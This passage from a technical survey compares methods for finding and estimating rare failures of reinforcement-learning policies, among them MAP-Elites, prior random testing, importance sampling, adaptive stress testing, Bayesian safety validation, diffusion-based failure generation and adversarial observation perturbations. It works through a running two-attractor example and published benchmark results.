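MAP-Elites groups rollouts by a few measurements. For Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues used the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. These measurements assign each rollout to a cell in a 50-by-50 grid, and each cell keeps only the start with the lowest reward so far. The algorithm picks a stored start, mutates it, runs the policy and finds the cell for the new rollout. It stores the new start there if the cell is empty or the new reward is lower than the stored start's. Failing starts stay in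 the grid, so the algorithm mutates them too.

Novelty Search, the other algorithm, ignores reward and favours starts whose behaviour is far from anything seen before. Each method had 5,000 tests per task. The table shows how many failures each found relative to random testing:

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
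| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

In Taxi, the policy picks up and drops off a passenger on a grid of streets. MDPFuzz outperformed random testing on a Taxi task in the same research group's replication, so these rankings can change between experiments that seem similar.

The results also depend on which measurements define a behaviour. Across four sets of measurements on Bipedal Walker, MAP-Elites always beat random testing, though its smallest lead was 11.5%. Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more.

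Even a varied set of failures may have one cause. On Lunar Lander, the failures from MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells than those from random testing, but their final states were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. A developer would probably want to treat these failures as one fault.

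### Spreading tests evenly and starting with the hard ones

Prior Random Testing, the method Lin and colleagues propose, needs only the range of each starting value and the tester's opinion about where the task is hardest. It uses no test results, so a tester could list all the starts before running any of them.

The method places each new test at the point farthest from its nearest earlier test. Suppose the starting condition is a single value between 0 and 1, and the tests so far are at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The widest gap is from 0.3 to 0.7, and its midpoint is 0.2 from the nearest test. The upper end of the range is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the next test goes there. The ends of a range are often the farthest points, so the method tests extreme values early.

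Finding the emptiest spot is much harder with many starting values, so the method sets one value at a time. It chooses the value with the widest gap and places the new test in that gap. It then keeps only the earlier tests that are close to the new one on that value and repeats this for the remaining values. A confidence setting controls how tightly new tests cluster around the chosen spots. If the tester believes the middle of the range is hardest, a final step swaps the ends and the middle.

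In the two-attractor example, the lower end of the range is farthest from the goal, so it is a reasonable guess for the hardest place to start. With the confidence setting that Lin and colleagues used, the first test aimed at that end has a little over a 70% chance of finding a failure, compared with 0.1% for a random test.

Lin and colleagues compared methods on policies that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests. This table shows the mean number of tests to the first failure over 20 repeats:

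| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Prior Random Testing | 62.65 | 70.15 | 444.3 | 524.9 |
| Random testing | 491.5 | 532.8 | 2,177.1 | 1,261.3 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341.4 | 616.1 | 96.0 | 1,268.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,182.6 | 613.5 | 1,502.4 | 1,116.6 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,616.5 | 566.9 | 656.1 | 1,789.3 |

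The known failure rates can be used to check the random-testing row. On Cart Pole, the first failure should take 100,000/226, or 442 tests on average. An average over 20 repeats has a standard error of about 22%, so 491.5 is within the expected variation. On Lunar Lander, the small differences between random testing, the fuzzers and MAP-Elites could easily be chance, but Prior Random Testing's lead is far too large to be.

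Prior Random Testing's lead is less secure on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with 47 starting values. Random testing took 1,261 tests, which was probably bad luck, because it should have needed about 893. Prior Random Testing needed 58% fewer tests than 1,261, but only 41% fewer than 893. In the worst case it took 1,461 tests, compared with 3,069 for random testing and nearly 8,000 for both CureFuzz and MAP-Elites.

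The prior helps most where the reward gives the search no direction. Every passing run on Cart Pole earns exactly 500, so a mutated start that passes never has a lower reward than its parent, and most sensitivity scores are zero. MDPFuzz therefore searches around starts that have already passed, which are worse places to look than random starts when failures cluster. On Lunar Lander, the reward misleads the search because some passing starts in the middle of the range earn low rewards and draw it away from the failures.

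The ranking reverses on Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out, and fails if it takes more than 200 steps. Lin and colleagues assumed that the hardest start was near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5 with no speed. Most failures were closer to −0.3, so the method spent many of its early tests in the wrong place. The method still needed about a fifth as many tests as random testing, but MDPFuzz needed far fewer. The car loses one point per step, so reward and the failure criterion measure nearly the same thing, and low-reward starts surround the failures.

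A difficulty prior can go wrong in other ways. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent passed a difficult task and failed an easier one, and they rely on spreading tests evenly to catch such cases. The "hardest" starts also depend on the limits the tester sets for the range. On Cart Pole, the extreme positions are far outside those that Gymnasium draws by default. A policy trained only on the default starts might fail there because the situation is unfamiliar as well as hard.

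### Why the two studies rate fuzzing differently

In their replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb counted all the faults found in 5,000 tests, and fuzzing usually beat random testing. Lin and colleagues instead counted the tests needed to find the first fault, and on Cart Pole MDPFuzz needed nearly five times as many as random testing.

The method that finds the most failures may not be the fastest to find the first. Suppose a search takes 2,000 tests to find its first failure and then stays in the same area, where half of the remaining 3,000 tests fail, for a total of about 1,500 failures. Random testing at a failure rate of 0.2% would find only about ten failures in the same 5,000 tests, but it would find the first after about 500. On Lunar Lander, for example, MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures as random testing in one study, but in the other it took about as long as random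 testing to find the first.

The policies also differed in quality. Mazouni and Gotlieb describe Lunar Lander, where the policy failed about 0.5% of the time, as by far their most difficult testing task, and the fuzzers only tied with random testing there. All four policies that Lin and colleagues tested failed less often than that, so the two studies agree more on this point than their main results suggest. Sensitivity scores should work better on a weak policy, because a small shift in the starting conditions is more likely to turn a pass into a failure and so identify a start near the edge of a failure region.

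Preparation runs don't explain the gap between the studies. Lin and colleagues rate the fuzzers lower, even though they gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz 2,000 random passing starts before they began to count. The replication counted its preparation runs within the 5,000. If Lin and colleagues had counted theirs, MDPFuzz would need about 2,096 tests on Mountain Car instead of 96, close to the figure for random testing. Anyone collecting 2,000 passing starts at random would also have a 67% chance of finding a failure along the way on Mountain Car and a 99% chance on Cart Pole. The 96 tests are therefore a fair measure only for a tester who already has a stock of passing runs.

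A test budget can also be too small for either kind of search to find many failures. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed each method 50 tests in their evaluation of *DreamTest*, which chooses tests with a learned failure predictor. MDPFuzz with the coverage model, MDPFuzz without it and random testing each averaged less than one new failure on a parking task and on DonkeyCar, a driving task, and no more than four on a humanoid robot.

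### The shapes of failure regions

How well a search works depends on how the failures are arranged. For each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues trained three policies with different algorithms and mapped each policy's failures with up to 100,000 tests. Some failures formed solid blocks, often where the task was hardest, and these blocks appeared in similar places for policies trained with different algorithms. Other failures were isolated points away from those areas.

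Results on Lunar Lander support the idea that blocks come partly from the task. Lin and colleagues found failures concentrated where the initial push was downwards and to the right. Mazouni and Gotlieb found a dense patch of failures in the same corner, and Gross and colleagues had already reported that the corner was especially unsafe in their random tests.

The points that look isolated may belong to small blocks of failures. Cart Pole has four starting values, so 100,000 evenly spread tests cover only about 18 levels of each. A failing block narrower than the gaps between those levels would show up as one red dot or not at all. Lunar Lander has only two starting values, so the same number of tests covers about 316 levels of each and gives a much sharper map. Such a map is impossible for Humanoid, because testing just two levels of each of its 47 values would take about 140 trillion runs.

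Methods that mutate known failures work well when failing starts form blocks, because a small change to a failing start usually gives another one. Prior Random Testing also works well if the blocks lie where the tester expects. When failures are isolated, none of these methods has much advantage over random testing unless the reward happens to drop nearby. Finding one isolated failure also does little to help locate the next.

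### Whether different searches find the same failures

Mazouni and Gotlieb compared where random testing and the two fuzzers found failures. On four of the seven tasks, including Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the failures from all three methods were intermixed. On CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found widely spread failures, while the fuzzers found clusters of failures in areas that random testing had covered less. On ACAS Xu, the three methods found mostly different failures, with some overlap. These comparisons rely on two-dimensional plots of the starting conditions, which can badly distort distances when each starting condition has 406 values, as on CARLA.

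On Coop Navi, He and colleagues saw a similar split. G-Model, which trains a generative model to propose test cases, found an average of 185 crashes, mostly with agents near the edges of the allowed area. CureFuzz found 85, but they were more widely spread. Concentrating on one part of the domain can also cause a method to miss nearly all failures. When Lin and colleagues ran G-Model 20 times on Mountain Car, with up to 100,000 tests per run, it found a failure only once.

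The number of crashes a search finds doesn't show how many came from similar starting conditions. When He and colleagues divided the ACAS Xu starts into a fine grid, MDPFuzz's 183 crashes fell in only about nine cells, and CureFuzz's 268 fell in 17. These cell counts can be compared only within a task, because on Coop Navi, which has many more starting values, nearly every crash fell in its own cell.

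A search that starts from known failures can return exact copies of them. On DonkeyCar, Xu and colleagues seeded a genetic algorithm with failures recorded during training. The algorithm mutates and selects starting conditions over many generations. The policy failed an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed tests, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of recorded failures. Nearly all of the 3.8 new failures were the same type of crash. When they instead used the same predictor to rank a fresh pool of random candidates, they found 12.2 new failures of about five types.

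The policy also keeps changing during training, so the finished version may succeed from a start where an early version failed. Xu and colleagues reran recorded starts with the final policies. On the parking task, 71 starts recorded as failures now passed and 20 recorded as passes now failed, which cut the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. On DonkeyCar, about 10% of the results changed, and the failure rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%.

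## Estimating rare failure probabilities and finding the likeliest failures

With importance sampling, a tester can search for failures and still estimate how often the policy would fail in use. The tester samples failure-prone starting conditions more often than they really occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling.

To see this in the two-attractor example, suppose that the starts follow a normal distribution with mean 1, which is the goal, and standard deviation 0.3. Starts below zero still fail, and their probability is now 4.3 in 10,000. The normal distribution has no upper limit, so there is also a second way to fail. A start above 2.236 jumps past both the goal and zero in its first step and ends at −1. The probability of such a start is about 1.9 in 100,000, which brings the total failure probability to 4.48 in 10,000. (Starts above about 2.85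 can jump back again and pass, but their probability is below one in a billion.)

Plain random testing would need about 2,200 rollouts for each failure on average, and about 53,000 for each failure of the second kind.

### How the weights work

Let p(x) be the probability density of start x and f(x) the chance that a rollout from x fails. The failure probability P is the average of f over p. Multiplying and dividing by another density q leaves it unchanged:

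P = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = ∫ f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The second form is an average over q, so the tester can draw n starts from q instead of p. Each rollout gives a result cᵢ, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the estimate is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The ratio w is the importance weight, and q is the proposal. If the proposal draws some start a hundred times as often as it really occurs, a failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. The average of P̂ over many repetitions of the experiment approaches P for any proposal that can draw every start from which failure is possible.

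For the two-attractor example, a natural proposal is a normal distribution centred on zero, the edge of the failure region, with the same standard deviation of 0.3. Half of its draws fail. The weight is exp((2s − 1)/0.18), which is 0.0039 just below zero and 0.0013 at −0.1. With 10,000 rollouts, the standard error is about 2% of the estimate. Plain random testing would need about 6.2 million rollouts to be as precise.

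### A tight interval around the wrong number

A typical run of those 10,000 rollouts gives an estimate of 4.29 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 4.13 to 4.45, which excludes the true value of 4.48. More rollouts make the problem worse, because the interval narrows around an estimate that is too low. With 100,000 rollouts, it runs from 4.24 to 4.34.

The estimate leaves out the second failure region. A sampler centred on zero draws a start above 2.236 about once in 22 trillion attempts. The formula is still correct on average, but only because such a draw would have a weight of at least 238 million. A run of 10,000 rollouts with one such draw would give a failure "probability" of more than 20,000. In practice, every run will miss the region, and its interval won't account for the omission because the tester calculates it from the failures that did come up.

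Here the missing region holds only 4% of the failure probability, so the estimate is nearly right. The error would matter more if a developer retrained the policy until it no longer failed below zero. The same sampler would then give an estimate of zero for a policy that still fails 1.9 times in 100,000.

A wider proposal fixes the problem in this example. With mean 1 and standard deviation 0.9, about 1,300 of 10,000 draws are below zero and 850 are above 2.236. The typical interval, 4.05 to 4.91, is nearly three times as wide as the first one, but it contains the true value. Plain testing would still need about 920,000 rollouts to get an interval this narrow.

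Widening the proposal soon stops working when a test case has many starting values. Each extra value that doesn't affect failure multiplies the average squared weight by about 2.2 if the tester widens it in the same way. With six such values, the wide proposal is less precise than plain random testing. A tester of a complex policy therefore needs some idea of where the failures are.

### Which starts to favour

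If f were known, there would be a best proposal, and Uesato and colleagues derived it in 2018 for policies whose rollouts involve chance. The estimate has the same mean for every valid proposal, so the best one has the smallest average squared term. Since c is 0 or 1, c² equals c, and its average at a given start is f(x). The quantity to minimise is therefore

∫ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) dx

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit. For any q that integrates to 1,

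(∫ p(x) √f(x) dx)² ≤ ∫ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) dx

The two sides are equal only when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), so the best proposal is the original density weighted by the square root of the failure chance.

The square root is easy to overlook, but drawing starts in proportion to fp without it produces many more failures than plain random testing and no gain in precision. If every start has at least a small chance of failing, putting q = fp/P into the integral gives P, the same value as for plain random testing.

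Suppose that half of all starts fail 1% of the time and the other half fail 0.01% of the time. Sampling in proportion to f would choose the first kind 100 times as often, but the rare failures of the second kind would have such large weights that the method would need as many rollouts as plain testing. The square root rule chooses the first kind only ten times as often and needs about 40% fewer rollouts than plain testing.

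When nothing after the start is random, f is always 0 or 1, so it equals its square root. The best proposal then draws only failing starts, in proportion to p, and the estimate has no error. Testers can't use this proposal in practice, because calculating its weights requires already knowing P.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A tester who doesn't know f has to learn an approximation to it, but a good policy produces almost no failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Fitting a classifier to its failures would have required far more episodes than the training itself.

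They used failures from earlier in training instead. Their failure predictor is a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from a starting condition, the agent's stage of training and the amount of random noise in its actions. For the humanoid, the predictor learned from the last 200,000 training episodes, so it needed no extra ones. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 candidate starts, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell.

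Across five humanoid agents, the search took a median of 33 episodes to find the first failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving task, it took 5 episodes, compared with 1,000. The humanoid search ran for about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing would have taken 77 hours. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training took a median of 10,000 episodes, and for one agent it found no failures.

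To estimate the failure probability, they drew starts from the original distribution and accepted each one with probability √f, using the predictor's estimate of f. This samples from the square-root proposal without requiring its formula. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to get within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. Plain testing needed 510,000, or 34 times as many. The speedup was smaller than the thousands-fold gain in finding a first failure because an estimate has to account for all failures, while a search can stop at the easiest one to find.

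The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the failure probability is a product, f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g describes how hard each start x is and h describes how weak each version θ of the agent is. Early versions then provide plenty of evidence about g. The predictor's estimate of h may be badly wrong for the final agent, but this error only multiplies f by a constant, which changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the proposal.

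The assumption can fail if late training creates new weaknesses. For example, Xu and colleagues' finished parking policy failed from 20 starting states where earlier versions had succeeded. A predictor trained on the earlier versions would probably rate such states as safe.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their accurate estimates show good coverage of the failures, because the variance would be very high if the sampler badly neglected any of them. But that high variance may never appear in a real sample, as the two-attractor example shows. Their better evidence is a check against 20 million plain episodes on the humanoid, though an estimate within a factor of three of the true value could still miss regions that hold more than half of the failure probability.

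They also suggest running plain tests alongside the guided ones and using the plain estimate if the plain tests find several failures. This guarantees that the whole procedure needs at most twice as many rollouts as plain testing. It is a sensible precaution, but finding a small missed region this way takes many rollouts. In the two-attractor example, a tester would need about 158,000 plain rollouts for a 95% chance of hitting the second region at least once.

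### Finding the likeliest path to a failure

Many failures result from a sequence of events during the rollout, such as a gust of wind followed by a bad sensor reading, and not from the start alone. Almost any system will fail if the events are extreme enough, so an engineer usually wants to know which failure is the most likely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a second agent to find it. At each step, this agent chooses a disturbance xₜ, and its aim is to

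maximise ∏ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the final state being a failure

Here p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of that disturbance in state sₜ, according to a model that the tester supplies. Lee and colleagues reward the agent with log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying densities. At the end, the agent gets a bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the rollout was from a failure. The gap between bonus and penalty has to be large enough that the agent prioritizes causing a failure over choosing likely disturbances.

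Suppose each step of the two-attractor example also adds a random push, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.025. From a start of 0.1, the policy alone would move the state to 0.125. A single push of −0.125, five standard deviations, would bring the state back to zero, and any stronger push would send it to −1. Two consecutive pushes of −0.076 and −0.061 would also bring it back to zero, and that pair has about 130 times the probability density of one large push followed by none. The likeliest failure is often caused by several moderate disturbances in a row, which a tester who tried only single large ones would miss.

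Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They couldn't read the software's internal state, so their agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds always returns the simulation to the same point. The agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and mostly explores the promising branches.

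The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. These counts don't measure the failure rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then chose the pilots' movements.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to an instruction. In one of these, a pilot told to climb began the climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction to climb, so they never separated vertically. The development team already knew of this fault, which suggests that the search was finding real problems.

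Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and the older system, TCAS, in parallel to find encounters in which only one of them failed. They searched 2,700 encounters for each kind of failure. Only ACAS X failed in 28 near-collision paths, which came from 10 encounters, and only TCAS failed in 39, which came from 22. In large random simulations, ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS, so both methods rank ACAS X as safer.

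Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) say in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the likeliest failure is useful partly because it bounds the likelihood of every other failure. The bound applies to each path separately and doesn't limit the total probability of failure. In the two-attractor example with uniform starts, all failing starts are equally likely, and together they make up a quarter of all starts. The bound also holds only if the search has found the true maximum. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search may reach only a local maximum, and that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. In the aircraft study, for example, the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive, which made some sudden manoeuvres look likelier than they are.

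A search for the most likely failure also tends to return the same kind of failure repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures found with the standard reward, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped, so no change to the driving policy could have prevented the collision.

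They then added a reward for paths that differed from the failures already found. With the same number of search iterations, the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in four a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car got too close to the first. In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, they counted only collisions in which the car had broken a set of formal driving rules. That search found cases where the car didn't stop at all because of sensor noise.

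The two-attractor example shows the same weakness. With normally distributed starts, the most likely failing start is just below zero, where the density is about 19 times the density at 2.236. A perfect search for the most likely failure would return that edge every time and miss the second region.

### Mapping whole failure regions

Bayesian safety validation, the method from Moss and colleagues, aims to chart every failure region. It fits a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of a test without running it. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the chance of failure at each untested point from the results nearby and also reports how uncertain that prediction is. Each round adds three tests, one from each of these rules:

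- Exploration picks a point where the surrogate is most uncertain.
- Boundary refinement picks a point where the predicted chance of failure is close to one half, which is where a failure region should end.
- Failure sampling draws a point from the predicted failure region, with likelier conditions more often.

After the last round, the tester evaluates the surrogate on a fine grid and adds up the probability of all the points that it classes as failures. Moss and colleagues tried each rule alone and then all three on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each version had 90 tests:

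| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 21.7% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

The version that found the most failures gave a poor estimate, and boundary refinement alone was nearly useless because it concentrated on one region. Exploration alone gave almost as good an estimate as the full method, but the full method also found a much more likely failure.

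The first two rules favour likely conditions at first and relax this preference with each round. In the two-attractor example, the density at a start of 2.3 is 0.00008 times the density at a start of 1. With the simplest setting, exploration multiplies the uncertainty by this ratio in the first round, but by its tenth root, 0.39, in the tenth. The method should therefore test the second failure region fairly soon if the tester has chosen a range that includes it. If the range stops at 2, the method will miss the region no matter how many rounds it runs.

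Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that locates a runway in camera images, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. Of 999 simulated tests, 571 were failures. They estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, so plain sampling would have produced about six. Nobody knows the true probability for this system, so the evidence that the estimate is accurate comes from the artificial problems.

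Scale is the main obstacle to using this method on trained policies. The time to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests. The grid had 500 levels for each of two conditions, or 250,000 points. With 500 levels for each of cart-pole's four starting values, it would have 62.5 billion. The tester can replace the grid with weighted samples, but the Gaussian process would still have to learn the shape of the failure regions in every dimension, and nearly all of the published tests have only one or two dimensions.

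### Generating failures of every kind

Another approach is to sample from the distribution of failures, so that each type appears as often as it would among real failures. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023, *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*) do this with a Markov chain, a sampler that moves from one disturbance sequence to another and spends more time where failures are more likely. Their chains follow the simulation's gradient, so the simulator must be differentiable. One of their test systems is a pendulum kept upright against random pushes by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning.

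Delecki and colleagues illustrate the danger of using a single chain with a problem much like the two-attractor example. A state follows a standard normal distribution and counts as a failure if it is below −5 or above 5. A single chain may sample only one of the two tails, because it would have to cross a wide region that contains no failures to reach the other. They therefore start several chains in different places, using ten for the pendulum.

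Running several chains makes the tester more likely to see each region, but the pooled sample may contain the regions in the wrong proportions. If five of ten chains settled in each region of the two-attractor example, the two would appear equally common, although the first is 23 times as probable as the second.

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, can represent more complicated sets of failures. They learn to turn random noise into realistic samples through a series of small corrections. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained diffusion models to generate sequences of sensor errors that make a simulated car collide with another at a crossroads. Each model began with random errors. In every round, it generated new sequences, the simulator measured how close the cars came, and the model trained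 on the most dangerous tenth of the sequences, so it gradually learned to produce collisions.

Unusually, they also measured how much of the real range of failures the models' generated failures covered. They ran plain random simulations for three weeks, up to 707 million for a single scenario, until they had at least 1,000 real collisions in each scenario. Coverage ranges from 0, when the generated failures capture none of the variety in the real ones, to 1, when they capture all of it. They compared the models with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits one bell-shaped distribution to the most dangerous samples.

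| Other car comes from | Collisions per million plain runs | Generated sequences that collide | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% | 0.80 | no failures found |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The diffusion models covered more of the variety of failures than the cross-entropy method in every case, but they still missed more than half of it for cars from the west. Their value also depends on how rare the failures are. For cars from the south, generated errors led to collisions about 150,000 times as often as ordinary errors did. For cars from the north, the increase was only about sixfold after 90 hours of training, so plain simulation would have been a reasonable choice. The tested car followed fixed driving rules, so the results may not carry over to a policy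 trained by reinforcement learning.

A generator can have high coverage and still miss a failure region. In the two-attractor example, about 42 of 1,000 real failures would come from starts above 2.236, so a generator that never produced one of those failures could still have a coverage of about 0.96.

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, work out when it helps to steer a diffusion model towards failures. Their model first learns what plausible scenarios look like. A score S, which should be higher for more dangerous scenarios, then changes the model's density p(x) to one proportional to

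p(x) exp(βS(x))

A larger β steers more strongly. Only selected scenarios go to the real simulator, which confirms any failure and supplies data to improve the score. Khandait and colleagues prove that steering raises the share of failures exactly when the average of exp(βS) is higher among failures than among passes. If every failure scores higher than every pass by at least m, the share of failures is at least

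1 / (1 + ((1 − P)/P) exp(−βm))

For a failure probability of 4.48 in 10,000 and βm = 10, at least 91% of the samples would fail. Khandait and colleagues warn that a large β also magnifies any errors in what the model has learned about plausible scenarios.

The proof guarantees that steering produces more failures, but not that it finds every kind. In the two-attractor example, a tester who had seen only the failures below zero might use the score S = −s, which rises as the start gets lower. With β = 11.1, steering changes the original distribution of starts to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, the same sampler that missed the second region. The share of failures rises from 4.48 in 10,000 to one half, but the starts above 2.236, which also fail, get the lowest scores.

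## Testing with worst-case errors in what the policy observes

Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing need a probability for each disturbance. For sensor errors, a tester often knows only how large the error can be, for example that a position reading may be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. The tester can then let an adversary choose the error at every step, within that limit, to make the policy do as badly as possible.

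### The true state and the altered one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this setting a state-adversarial decision process. Each step has three parts:

1. The adversary reads the true state s and picks an altered state ŝ from the perturbation set B(s).
2. The policy receives only ŝ and takes the action a = π(ŝ).
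3. The environment moves on from the true state, so s' = g(s, π(ŝ)).

B(s) usually contains every state that differs from s by at most ε in each component. The adversary can't directly change the environment. For example, a wrong GPS reading doesn't move a car, but it can make the policy steer the car into a wall.

The adversary also has more information than the policy. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), for example, the attacker knows the true state, and the strongest attacks also use the values the policy has learned for its actions. A faulty sensor's errors aren't chosen to exploit this information, so the worst case gives an upper limit on the damage from such errors but doesn't predict the actual damage.

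In the two-attractor example, the action becomes a = ŝ − ŝ³, where the observed state ŝ is within 0.1 of the true state s. Suppose the reading is always 0.1 too low. From a start at 0.05, the policy observes −0.05 and moves the state down, and the true state is below zero after four steps. At 0.1, the policy observes zero and the state doesn't move. Above 0.1, the policy still moves the state up. The boundary of the failure region has therefore moved from 0 to 0.1, so failing starts cover 0.6 of the total length of 2, and the failure probability rises from 25% to 30%.

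No other errors of this size do more harm. When the true state is between 0.1 and 0.9, every permitted reading is between 0 and 1, where the policy always moves up. Above 0.9 the adversary can push the state down, but even from 1.5 the state can't fall below 0.87 in one step, and from there it rises again.

Random errors of the same size, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step, leave the failure probability at 25%, because some starts just above zero now fail but equally many just below zero now pass. A start at 0.05 fails only about 3 times in 1,000. But a miscalibrated sensor that always reads 0.1 too low raises the failure probability as much as the adversary does.

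The gap can be much larger in simulated robots. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested a running robot called HalfCheetah. An ordinary policy scored 7,117 without observation errors and 5,486 with random ones. When a trained adversary produced the errors, under the same limit on their size, the policy scored −660 because the robot ran backwards.

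### Why an adversary can learn the worst errors

When the tested policy is fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's action is the altered state ŝ, the next state is g(s, π(ŝ)), and the adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. This is a reinforcement learning problem, so a tester can train the adversary with the same algorithms used to train the policy.

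The lowest total reward V(s) that the adversary can force from state s satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of [r + γV(s')], where s' = g(s, π(ŝ))

Here r is the policy's reward for the step, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the environment or the policy involves chance, the bracketed term becomes an average. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the exact worst case from any initial guess.

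In the two-attractor example, each repetition covers one more step. In one step, the adversary can push the state across zero only if it starts below 0.020. This threshold rises to 0.036 with two steps and 0.089 with ten, approaching a limit of 0.1.

Real tasks have too many states for this calculation, so a neural network has to learn the adversary from rollouts, and it may not find the worst one. The policy's lowest score against any trained adversary is therefore an optimistic estimate of its true worst case. Only a proof can give a lower bound on the worst-case score.

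A policy can be vulnerable even if it contains no neural network. Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed the best policy for a small grid with a target and several traps, and stored it as a table. An adversary that could misreport the agent's position only as a neighbouring cell repeatedly led the agent into a trap. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, illustrate this kind of weakness with a choice between a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather but bad in fog, however smoothly the policy responds to what it observes. A neural network can also be vulnerable because its output jumps when its input barely changes. A tester can find such jumps by checking one state at a time, but finding a badly chosen route requires following the consequences over many steps.

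### From one-step attacks to trained adversaries

The earliest attacks came from image recognition. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library of attacks and defences, credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration on reinforcement learning policies, in 2017. Their attack calculates how each part of the observation affects the policy's preference for its current action, then shifts every part by ε in the direction that weakens that preference. Later versions take several smaller steps, recalculating after each, which often works better.

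These attacks are very effective against policies that play Atari games from screen images. Zhang and colleagues used a ten-step attack that could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its brightness range. It lowered an ordinary policy's Pong score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest.

When actions are continuous, as in robot control, there is no single preferred action to displace. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, from the same 2020 paper, instead finds the altered state that changes the action most, whether or not that change does harm. In the two-attractor example, MAD lowers the reading when the state is just above zero, which pushes the state down, and raises the reading when the state is just below zero, which pushes the state back up. Every run that starts between −0.1 and 0.1 ends up hovering within 0.025 of zero, and half of these runs finish on the passing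 side. The failure probability under this attack is 25%, the same as with no attack.

Other attacks use a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. They search for an altered state that makes the policy choose an action with a low Q. Early versions used the value function from training, but it may be inaccurate, and some algorithms never learn Q(s, a). Robust SARSA, also by Zhang and colleagues, learns a new Q from the tested policy's own rollouts. A penalty keeps Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because sharp changes would send the search in useless directions.

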